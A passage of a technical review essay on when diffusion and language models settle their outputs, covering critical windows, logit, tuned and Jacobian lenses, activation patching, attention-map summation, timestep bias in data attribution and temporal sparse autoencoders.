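The coefficient $a$ pushes the classes apart and grows as noise falls, $b$ is positive and keeps them at a finite distance, and $h$ measures how uneven the split is. When $h = 0$, the hump divides evenly in two, which is called a pitchfork. When $h \neq 0$, the hump drifts towards one class and becomes that class's hump. The other class appears later as a new hump, when $4a^3 = 27bh^2$. This is called a fold, and it is the normal case for real data.

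If 75% of the two-point data are at +1, for example, the population still has only one hump at $\sigma = 1$, near +0.9. A second one appears near −0.7 when $\sigma$ has fallen to 0.70. A run at $x = -1$ when $\sigma = 1$ already has a 71% chance of ending there, but the majority's bell curve covers the minority hump. The second hump's late appearance therefore does not show that runs ending at −1 are decided late.

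Nested classes produce several transitions. If the data lie in two distant pairs, at −5 and −3 and at 3 and 5, the pairs separate when $\sigma$ is a little under 4, but the members of each pair separate only at about 1. A run at $x = 4$ with $\sigma = 2$ is therefore 99.9% certain to end in the right-hand pair, with exactly even odds of ending at 3 or 5. The same principle would explain why, in Khilar's images, the choice between vehicle and animal was fixed before the class was.

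### One theorem for images and text

These results depend on Gaussian noise, but language models add tokens instead of removing noise. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) proved a theorem that covers both kinds of generation. They consider a process that degrades a finished output in stages, each depending only on the one before, such as adding noise to an image or deleting tokens from the end of a text. Generation reverses this process. They also treat the model's outputs as a mixture of groups, such as cats, dogs and trucks.

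Suppose we degrade a picture of a cat and let the model complete it again. After slight degradation the result is still a cat, and after severe degradation it could be anything. Li and colleagues ask when there is a range in between where the result is some animal, but no longer specifically a cat. They use the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Their theorem needs two conditions at the chosen level of degradation:

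- Degraded animals and degraded non-animals are almost perfectly distinguishable, with a distance of at least $1 - \epsilon^2$.
- Degraded cats and degraded animals in general are almost indistinguishable, with a distance of at most $\epsilon$.

The completed pictures then have nearly the same distribution as the model's animals in general. The distance between the two is at most

$$\epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

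where $W$ is the probability of a non-animal divided by that of an animal.

The bound is the sum of two small errors. If degraded cats look like degraded animals in general, completing them can't restore the difference, because processing never adds information about the original. And if a degraded animal hardly ever looks like a degraded truck, the model will hardly ever complete it as one. The bound doesn't require bell-shaped clusters, and it doesn't get worse as the dimension of the data increases.

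A critical window is the stretch of generation in which the result narrows from the larger group to the smaller one. For two Gaussian clusters with unit spread and centres at $\pm\mu$, the window lies around $t = \ln\lVert\mu\rVert$, so clusters further apart separate earlier in generation. Its width depends on $\epsilon$ but not on the dimension, though it can still be wide. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the edges that Li and colleagues derive are about 4.4 apart in $t$, a factor of nearly 80 in noise level. These edges are conservative, and the actual change happens well inside them.

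Another of their examples does have a short window. Suppose a model can produce only two strings, which differ in 100 places, and the degradation hides each symbol independently with probability $t$. Seeing any one of those 100 places identifies the string. For $n$ differing places, the window runs from $t = (1-\epsilon)^{1/n}$ down to $t = \epsilon^{2/n}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, the choice is still open when 0.1% of the symbols are visible and practically certain once 4.5% are, however long the strings are.

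The window is short here because any one of many symbols is enough to reveal the answer. It can be long when each step reveals only a little. Li and colleagues also model solving a maths problem as a random walk, in which a strong solver steps forward with probability $0.5 + \Delta$ and a weak one with probability $0.5 - \Delta$. The time needed to tell them apart is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so halving $\Delta$ makes the window four times as long.

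The theorem also implies that the order of decisions depends on how the model generates as well as on the data. If a process fills in the parts of an output in a fixed order, it settles them in that order. Noise blurs the whole output at once and hides small differences first, so diffusion, which removes the noise, tends to settle coarse features before fine ones. A language model writes from left to right, so it can settle a minor detail in the first sentence long before the main point of the last.

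Li and colleagues checked this by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to fill the blank in each of five sentences with one of two words, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They cut the answer off at different points, let the model finish it again and recorded how often it made the same choices, using 10,000 generations. The probability of the same choice jumped exactly where the two words first differ. This confirms the theorem in a case that suits it perfectly, since no text can contain both choices for the same blank. The test does not show how strongly the model favoured one word just before it wrote the first letter.

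### The synchronization gap in a trained image model

A more demanding test uses a prediction about pairs of runs. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models*, analysed two coupled diffusion processes. What the processes have in common can settle before their differences do, and they call the interval between the two a synchronization gap. In a follow-up, *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) looked for a related gap between coarse and fine structure in DiT-XL/2, an image generator with 28 transformer layers.

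Researchers ran two copies of the model side by side from different starting noise and let each copy's attention layers read from the other. A number $g$ between 0 and 1 set the strength of the coupling. After a chosen step they cut the connection, let the copies finish independently and compared the two images. The later they cut it, the more alike the images became. They counted coarse structure as settled at the cutting step where agreement between shrunken versions of the images had made half its total rise. They timed fine structure the same way, using the detail lost in shrinking.

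At medium and strong coupling, coarse structure settled about 40 steps before fine structure in a 100-step run, which fits the general prediction that coarse decisions come first. The theory also predicted that strong coupling would remove this gap, because the part of the attention signal that should cause it shrinks in proportion to $(1-g)/(1+g)$. Inside the network, coarse and fine differences between the copies behaved differently without coupling, mainly in the last five or so layers, and this contrast had almost gone at $g = 0.3$, as predicted. But the 40-step gap in the finished images remained even at full coupling. Albrychiewicz and colleagues suggest that their single-layer theory leaves out effects from the separate network that turns the model's output into pixels and from the accumulation of many steps.

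The evidence is also thin. It comes from 32 pairs of runs, mostly of one image class. The times come from smooth curves fitted to medians, which cannot show how abruptly any one pair settled. On the main measure of when the copies reach the same kind of image, the estimate fell from step 64 at $g = 0.1$ to step 44 at $g = 1$, but the 95% intervals overlap (50 to 97 and 36 to 59). So the order of coarse and fine is fairly convincing, but the explanation for it is not.

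### One decision or several?

If the data have several levels of classes, a run might settle each level at a separate time or all of them at once. Chertkov studied this in spin glasses, which are collections of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Some pairs have lower energy when they align and others when they oppose each other, and no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. The low-energy arrangements therefore form groups within groups. With up to 24 magnets, there are at most about 17 million arrangements, so a computer can list them all and calculate the exact probability that a run will end in each group, without restarts or trained probes.

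Chertkov counted a run as committed to a group when the probability of ending there first exceeded 0.9. He merged commitments into one event if they came within a factor of two in signal-to-noise ratio. In glasses with 16 magnets, runs averaged 2.55 commitments in 1.50 events. All commitments fell in one event in 51% of runs, in two events in 46%, and in three or more in 2%. When there were two events, the first typically decided between an arrangement and its mirror image, with every magnet flipped, and the second settled several finer levels together. In one glass with 24 magnets, runs averaged 3.58 commitments in 2.05 events.

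The finer levels coincide because their groups differ by similar amounts. Chertkov predicts that a choice between two equally likely groups is half resolved at a signal-to-noise ratio of about $1.044/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest variance within the group that is splitting. Depth in the tree affects this value only by changing $\lambda$. In the sparser of the two kinds of glass he studied, roughly 70% of the measured times for the finer levels were within 30% of the predicted value. The formula can be far off when one group is much more likely than the other.

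The probability of a subgroup can't reach 0.9 before the probability of the group that contains it does, so the order from coarse to fine is partly built into the definition. The first crossing of 0.9 is also not strictly a commitment time, because the probability later fell below 0.8 in 14% of runs for the mirror choice and in 12% for the first finer level.

Chertkov also gives an example of an average that hides decisions. In the 24-magnet glass, he tracked how quickly the model's overall estimate of the final arrangement sharpened, averaged over runs and all magnets. This rate had a single broad peak that covered both the mirror choice and the finer ones. When he measured the information about each level separately, he found that the mirror choice came earlier than the finer ones, by a factor of 2.4 in signal-to-noise ratio.

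The opposite mistake is also possible. In a control with only two real groups, the same analysis found an early decision and a much later one, but the later one only split random variation within a group, so well-separated windows don't prove that a model works through a hierarchy of choices.

### When outcomes overlap

This theory works best when the outcomes are clearly different. Suppose that instead of two points the data form two bell curves with centres at ±1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 each. The population then never has two humps, even after all the noise has gone. A finished output at $x = 1$ has only an 80% probability of belonging to the right-hand group, so its group was not certain at any point in the run. A researcher could assign every positive output to one class and then use restarts to find a commitment time for each run. But for runs that end close to 0, that time would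 come at the very end and would depend on where the researcher placed the boundary between classes.

The theorem of Li and colleagues gives no useful bound here. The total variation distance between the two finished groups is about 0.6, so $\epsilon$ would have to be at least 0.64. That makes the bound about 1.09, but the distance can never exceed 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no level of degradation at which both of their conditions hold. Many outcomes that people care about, such as whether an answer is evasive or merely cautious, are more like these overlapping curves than like two separate points. Some image classes overlap too. Khilar found that pairs of CIFAR-10 classes overlap so much along the best straight lines through pixel space that two humps never appear, and he needed a trained classifier to see them separate.

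Even where the theorem applies, it describes groups of outputs, not single runs. In the example with two strings, one run may reveal a telling symbol almost immediately and another only after 4% of the text is visible. Both times fall within the window, but the window doesn't show when a particular run reveals its symbol.

A response does not have to contain a short decisive window. Li and colleagues cut models' responses to competition maths problems at successive points, completed each 100 times, and looked for increases of more than 0.5 in the probability of reaching the original answer from one cut to the next. They found such a jump in 42% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen-2.5-7B. In the remaining responses, the answer may have been nearly certain from the start, or its probability may have risen in smaller steps.

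## Reading the prediction at each transformer layer

A single pass through a transformer's layers involves no randomness, since the program samples a token only after the last layer has produced its scores. Restarting the same pass from layer 5 or layer 25 therefore gives exactly the same scores, so restarts can't show at which layer the prediction became fixed. Researchers instead try to read a provisional next-token prediction from the state after each layer, and look for the layer from which it keeps matching the final prediction. Which layer this seems to be depends heavily on how they read the state.

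### The logit lens

A transformer first rescales its last state. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get a score (called a logit) for each token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operations to the state $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

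$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The last state is $h_\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer is "red", which the model can reach only by working out that the prompt is about Mars. They saved the state after each of a series of layers, numbered by percentage of the model's depth, and listed the top tokens. Before layer 58, the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". After that, it produced "Mars" and then "red". Results from other lenses contradict two conclusions that someone using only the logit lens would draw: that the model formed no relevant idea in the first half of its layers, and that it chose "red"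 quite late.

### Translating a state before reading it

An early layer may hold useful information in different coordinates from the last one. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring this prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The lens can therefore use any information that helps predict the final output, even if the model has not yet computed that output. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards and never ranked "Mars" first.

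Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, measures cause and effect. If we change the state at layer $\ell$ very slightly, the final state changes too, and the Jacobian is the matrix that relates the two changes. They computed it on 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each and averaged:

$$J_\ell = \left\langle \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \right\rangle.$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $t$ is the token whose state changes, and $t'$ is the same token or any later one. The angle brackets mean an average over all such pairs of tokens in all the samples. The lens then reads $J_\ell h_\ell$ in place of $h_\ell$. (With the identity matrix for $J_\ell$, it would be the logit lens again.)

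| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% to about 58% | fragments | red | color |
| Above that | Mars, then red | red | Mars, then red |
| Last few layers | red | red | red |

The Jacobian lens averages translations but keeps the states it translates separate. Each layer and token therefore still has its own readout, and the averaging does not blur the timing as a mean of activations would. The averaging is meant to remove effects peculiar to one prompt. In the Mars prompt, a slight push towards "Mars" also makes the model more likely to say "red", because later layers turn "Mars" into "red". Across a thousand unrelated texts, that push more consistently makes the model say "Mars". A small sample seems to be enough. With ten prompts, the lens already beat the other two at recovering intermediate concepts that the experimenters knew the model needed, and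 more prompts brought only modest gains.

The average also discards information. In any one context the true Jacobian is $J_\ell + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ averages to zero over contexts, and the lens ignores $\Delta$. If a direction raises the score of "red" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the lens shows no effect. An effect that occurs in only 1% of contexts shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The lens is therefore most likely to miss a choice that depends on something unusual about the current prompt. It can also miss effects that appear only after a large change, since the Jacobian describes the effects of small changes.

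Averaging over later tokens also makes commitment harder to study. The top word in the Jacobian lens may be one the model will output next, much later or never, so it is not necessarily a provisional answer. Of the three lenses, this one is the worst at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an advantage because they are looking for intermediate steps.

The lens works best on arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, the intermediate value 21 ranked first at about layer 71, 42 ranked first about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so the gap between 21 and 42 is only about two readings, but experiments that changed the internal states showed the same order.

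If a word doesn't appear in a lens's output at some layer, that is only weak evidence that the layer lacks the information. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, studied two models that move through a maze drawn in text. They tried to read which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer immediately. The Jacobian lens, used directly as a classifier, scored 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and 33% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 25% for guessing. Small neural-network probes at the same layers scored 86% and 63%.

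### How far the onset can move

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, compared the raw logit lens with a tuned lens on the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which his model completes with "worst". The small model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and he designed its units to be easy to interpret. He decoded what each layer added to the state. With the logit lens, words related to the answer appeared only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, "worst" was among the top five tokens at layer 3, and "opposite" ranked first at layer 5. Related words therefore appeared six layers earlier with the tuned lens, a difference of half the network's depth.

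However, Oskin applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt, while he read each layer's contribution with the tuned lens at whichever token gave the most relevant words. Searching over tokens makes an early match more likely under any lens. "Worst" also ranked only fifth at layer 3, was missing from the layer 4 list and did not rank first until layer 9. So the example shows that relevant information can be readable much earlier than the logit lens suggests, but it does not show that the model's prediction was already "worst" by layer 3. His wider comparison is better evidence that the lens itself matters. In the middle layers, the logit lens decoded correctly about 5% to 8% of the time, while a learned linear lens reached 30% to 36%.

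### Early guesses and later revisions

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and recorded each layer's top prediction for the next token. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English text, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these common first-layer tokens and nearly all of the rare ones. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

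The evidence that guesses are revised is convincing, but the guesses may come partly from the lens rather than the model. Without information about the context, the best prediction is a common word, both for the model and for a lens trained to match its output. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's entire advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. Gupta and colleagues tested whether training favours common tokens by training a new lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This makes a simple training bias unlikely, but a lens might still predict common words when a state contains little it can use. The logit lens instead predicts mostly rare tokens in the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its known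 failure there.

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual output token ranked first. In models with 32 layers, this was on average around layer 5 for words like "the" and close to layer 20 for nouns and verbs. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a fact whose answer was three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are written, as "York" is after "New". A token can reach first place and then lose it, so they repeated the analysis using the layer at which the token entered the top ranks for the last time. This is closer to a commitment time, and the results were similar.

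Multiple-choice questions showed two phases. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top ranks, and the later layers chose among them. This finding comes from mean ranks over many questions, which are weak evidence of when the model settled any one question. In a sentiment task, for example, "positive" was ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. If the two labels always held the top two places, a mean rank of 1.4 for "positive" would only mean that it led on 60% of the questions, and the model could have settled every question many layers earlier.

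An experiment without a lens supports the two phases. Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to copy the model's state at the answer position in a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied a later one. In three of the models, this switch came close to the layer at which the tuned lens first showed only valid options in the top places. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the transition too late because it kept ranking "neutral", which was not an option, among the top sentiment words.

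### Do harder problems use more layers?

If models commit as soon as they have an answer, easy problems should need fewer layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short family stories. In one, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to say that she is Michael's "daughter". That story has two links, and the hardest stories had ten. They used 100 stories of each length and pretrained models of 120 million to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and LLaMA families. They chose the logit lens over a lens trained to account for later processing because they wanted to know how close each state was to giving the answer directly.

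In every model, family words became highly probable around two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, this happened at the same layer for easy and hard stories, and these models answered poorly anyway. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on shorter stories than on longer ones. Curth and colleagues describe this as limited evidence of adaptive depth. The evidence was clearer in models they trained further on the task, particularly when the training was not designed to preserve general language ability.

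They also used patching to follow information as it moved between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original state at one token and one layer. If restoring the state at the changed word brings back the original answer, the information needed from that word has not yet moved to other tokens. If restoring the state at the last token brings it back, all the relevant information has already reached that token. In longer stories, this transfer generally started earlier and took more layers. The published curves average over about 30 stories for each setting, so they don't show how abrupt the transfer was in any one story.

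Two studies from 2025, by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, had found no sign that harder problems use more depth. Both averaged their depth measures over all the tokens of an answer, whereas Curth and colleagues allowed only one-token answers. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest why this could matter. If a harder question moved the first token of a ten-token answer from layer 20 to layer 27 and left the other nine unchanged, the average would move by only 0.7 layers. The studies also used different tasks and measures, so averaging is only a possible explanation for the disagreement.

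### One number for all the layers

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, average over depth itself. They trained a transformer with three layers to reason in six internal vectors before it answers. In the simplest task it receives three numbers $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and has to compute

$$s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, $s_2$ is 13 and the answer $s_3$ is 16.

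At each of the six vectors, Liang and Pan used the logit lens to find the probability of the correct $s_2$, then averaged it over all layers and all test inputs. The averages, which lay between 0.359 and 0.709, show that $s_2$ was readable somewhere in the network at every vector for at least some inputs, but not at which layer. An average of 0.67 could mean that $s_2$ was certain after two of the three layers and unreadable after the other, that its probability was 0.67 after each layer, or that it was certain after every layer in two-thirds of the runs and unreadable in the rest. The average also depends on how many layers the model has, since adding an early layer where $s_2$ is unreadable would lower it. Using a separate probe for each layer, Liang and Pan could locate the information. They could read $s_2$ after the second layer at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the first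 of the six vectors.

Dimofte and colleagues kept the layers separate and averaged over tokens and reasoning traces. In GPT-OSS-20B, the mean log-probability the Jacobian lens gave to direction words was highest at layer 15. The accuracy of their probes barely changed between layers 11 and 20, however, so this peak may not mark where the model chooses its direction. Accuracy depended more on the choice of token. At every layer, the probes were 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate at tokens where the lens favoured direction words than at random tokens.

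### Answers that later layers replace or ignore

The main objection to dating commitment with a lens is that later layers can still replace the top token. In Curth and colleagues' experiment, the logit lens gave the correct answer to up to 50% of the ten-link stories at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning. By the last layer, accuracy had fallen back to 10%, and the top token was often a blank line of underscores. The researchers suspect this was partly because the model had been trained for a different prompt format. Dating commitment by the first appearance of the right answer would have been wrong for many of these stories. Requiring the token to stay on top until the end avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show whether the model used the information that the lens found.

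Liang and Pan tested this by pairing prompts that had the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$, and copying the state at one position from the second prompt into the first. Copying the state at the opening marker changed the first prompt's answer to the second's in 90% of cases. The rate was 80% at the first vector, 72% at the second and 0.5% at the fifth. Yet probes could read $s_2$ almost perfectly at all six vectors. Most of the information the probes found in the last two vectors seems to have made no difference to the answer.

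Those vectors are still useful. In another experiment, Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from reading the opening marker, the six vectors and the closing marker, and accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%. When they left only the fifth vector available, accuracy was 47%. The likely explanation is that the fifth vector holds a usable copy of $s_2$, but replacing it alone has no effect while the earlier copies are intact.

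The same problem affects amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe as a way to test whether a model uses what a probe has found. If the probe reads a property along the direction $w$, the experimenter removes that direction from the state,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

and lets the model continue. If the output gets worse, the model probably needed the property, provided that the removal didn't damage anything else. If nothing changes, the model may have used another copy.

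Swapping one concept for another gives more specific evidence. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and swapped the Jacobian lens's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so they also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the order in which the lens shows the steps, at least when a swap succeeds.

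The model doesn't always use a concept that appears in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in. When it was asked for a famous author in that language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish. The pattern was nearly the same across eight passages. A lens reading of "Spanish" would therefore have predicted the effect of the swap in some tasks but not in others.

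Gurnee and colleagues also found a sharp change without using a lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the name of the country with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the blend passed a threshold, then switched to the other. The plot aligns each run to its own threshold, which can create a false jump, but this is unlikely to explain the difference because the early layers were aligned the same way and still changed gradually. Even with the most ambiguous blends, individual runs in the middle and late layers mostly favoured one country or the other, so averaging them would have suggested an undecided state that few of them were in.

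## Reading the state at each denoising step

A diffusion model runs its whole network at every denoising step. Generating one image can therefore produce 30 or 50 sets of activations for each layer, and the easiest way to summarise them is to add them up.

### Attention maps summed over time

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion read the prompt through cross-attention. At each step, every patch of the unfinished image gets a score for every word in the prompt, and the score controls how strongly that word affects that patch. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarged these scores to the size of the image and summed them:

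$$D_k(x,y) = \sum_{\text{steps, layers, heads}} F_k(x,y).$$

Here $F_k(x,y)$ is the score of word $k$ at point $(x,y)$, and the heads are parallel attention units within a layer. The result is one heat map per word. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) writes the same map as an average over heads and steps, which changes its scale but not its shape.

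Tang and colleagues compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in generated images. On realistic prompts, the overlap between map and outline was about 61% of the area covered by either, compared with 21% for a map that covered the whole picture. The match got worse when they used only the first or only the last denoising steps. Summing over the denoising steps is therefore a good way to locate an object in the finished image.

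An attention map summed over all denoising steps doesn't show when an object reached its position. According to *D-Fusion* (2025), early maps locate objects poorly, maps from the middle of the run mark their positions, and late maps concentrate on details such as a cat's face. The sum combines all three. If attention for "bird" were on the left of the picture for 15 steps and on the right for 15, the sum would be the same as if it had been split evenly between the two sides for all 30.

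Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept the attention maps from all 30 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separate. They used 60 prompts with 16 starting noises each, and measured how spread out each map was and how much it changed from one step to the next. In their main example, the maps changed much more in the early steps than in the late ones. But they averaged these curves over the 16 starting noises, so a smooth curve could hide a sudden shift in each run. They also say that the four phases in their display are a convention of the interface.

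### Training images and the noisiest timesteps

In an attention map, the scores of all the words at one patch add up to 1 at every step, so every step has the same total weight. Gradients have no such limit, and this causes trouble for training-data attribution, which tries to find the training images that most influenced a given picture. A common method, TracIn, computes

$$\text{influence}(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(w_k, z') \cdot \nabla\ell(w_k, z),$$

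where $z$ is a training image, $z'$ is the picture under study, $w_k$ are the model's weights at a saved point in training and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the change in the weights that would most increase the model's error on an image. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $z$ also reduced the error on $z'$.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, adapted this by averaging the gradient for $z'$ over timesteps (noise levels). For $z$, they used the timestep that the training program happened to draw for it. In a model trained on 10,000 artworks, gradients tended to be much longer at noisy timesteps, so these timesteps dominated the average, and a training image assigned one of them looked influential for almost any picture. Xie and colleagues took 500 training images with scores near zero and recomputed each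 score at the timestep that gave the longest gradient. The images rose in the ranking by an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000.

Dividing every gradient by its length removes most of this bias. For a model of celebrity faces, Xie and colleagues listed the ten most influential training images for each of 16 pictures. The correction raised the share of distinct entries from 31% to 96%. The bias was easy to miss when they searched 5,000 photographs of planes for 200 handwritten zeros. The method found the zeros about equally well with or without the correction, since unusual images have long gradients anyway.

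Replacing the average with a single timestep doesn't solve the problem. The resulting ranking of training images correlated only 0.72 to 0.73 with the ranking from all 1,000 timesteps, whereas the ranking from 50 evenly spaced timesteps correlated more than 0.99. Accuracy also fell slightly. The table gives the share of planes among the 200 images rated most influential for a picture of a plane.

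| | One fixed timestep | 50 timesteps | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradients | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Gradients scaled to equal length | 94% | 95% | 95% |

Equal scaling mattered far more than the number of timesteps. But planes made up 5,000 of the 5,200 training images, so a random list would score about 96%. The test shows how much damage the bias did, but not that the corrected method finds the right planes.

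Weighting all timesteps equally is still a choice. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) also scales each timestep's gradient to length 1, but *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), which compares image patches instead of gradients, found a stronger signal at low noise and selects its timesteps accordingly.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, avoid averaging over steps. They argue that two training images can have the same overall score even if one mattered early and the other late, for example because one contributed the dog and the other the watercolour style. At each step they run the network twice on the same noisy picture, changing only the property of interest in the instruction, then join the differences end to end in step order. They tested this on a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles and then asked to draw red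 triangles. Of the ten training images ranked highest for shape, 92% were triangles, compared with 34% for an older gradient method called TRAK. The new method also differs from TRAK in its paired comparisons and in how it discounts variation common to all training images, so keeping the order of the steps may explain only part of the gain.

### Sparse autoencoders and time

Researchers can train a separate sparse autoencoder for each denoising step of a diffusion model, or a single one for all the steps. In 2025, Tinaz and colleagues trained one for each step. This keeps the steps separate, but feature 12 at one step then has no built-in connection to feature 12 at the next. SAeUron, also from 2025, uses one dictionary of features for all the steps, so feature 12 is the same feature at every step.

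The same feature can mean different things at different timesteps. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) took features from SAeUron's dictionary and constructed images that activate them strongly at particular timesteps. For each feature, they chose up to three timesteps at which it was most often among the 20 most active. One feature produced human figures at two of its three timesteps and plain images at the third. It could also reach its highest activation, 6.7, at the one of the three where it was active least often. Averaging its activation over all timesteps would hide both facts.

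Another option is to give the autoencoder the timestep. *TIDE* (2026), by Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, does this for transformer-based image generators by adjusting the input according to the timestep. *DifFRACT* (2026) shows how much the timestep can matter for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer component's output from its input. Without the timestep, the transcoders for the text part of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

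Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended a single time-aware dictionary to four parts of the generator SDXL and all 50 of its steps. This let them follow concepts through both the network and time, and they found that activity related to a concept moved from an early part of the network to later parts during a run. However, they chose the features for each concept by taking the difference between prompts with and without it and averaging that difference over steps, which could exclude a feature that matters only briefly.

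All of these designs describe what is present at a step. If a feature is active from step 20 to step 50, they do not show whether its content entered once and stayed or the network kept adding it.

### Separating new content from old

In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a diffusion model's state carries over from earlier steps. They recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps of a 50-step run, about ten steps apart, with 1,280 numbers for each of 64 positions in the image. Copying the activations from one recorded step explained 57% of the variance at the next recorded step, and a fitted linear prediction explained 67%.

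This is a problem for an autoencoder trained on whole runs, with the six moments joined into one long vector. Suppose something new enters at moment 2 with strength 1, and 90% of its strength carries over from each moment to the next.

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Part not predicted from the moment before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

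A feature that reproduces the activations has to cover four moments, although only one thing happened. Yeung and colleagues' method, ReSAE, learns from the unpredicted part instead. For each position and each pair of neighbouring moments, it fits a matrix $W_i$ and a vector $b_i$ that predict the activation $a_i$ from $a_{i-1}$, and keeps the residual:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The autoencoder then learns to rebuild $[a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5]$. This list contains the same information as the original activations, because the fitted predictions can turn it back into them. But an error that carries forward in the predicted way now counts once instead of at every later moment.

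Each feature still has a course over the whole run. If $u_i$ is what the feature adds at moment $i$, its effect on the activations is

$$\phi_i = W_i \phi_{i-1} + u_i,$$

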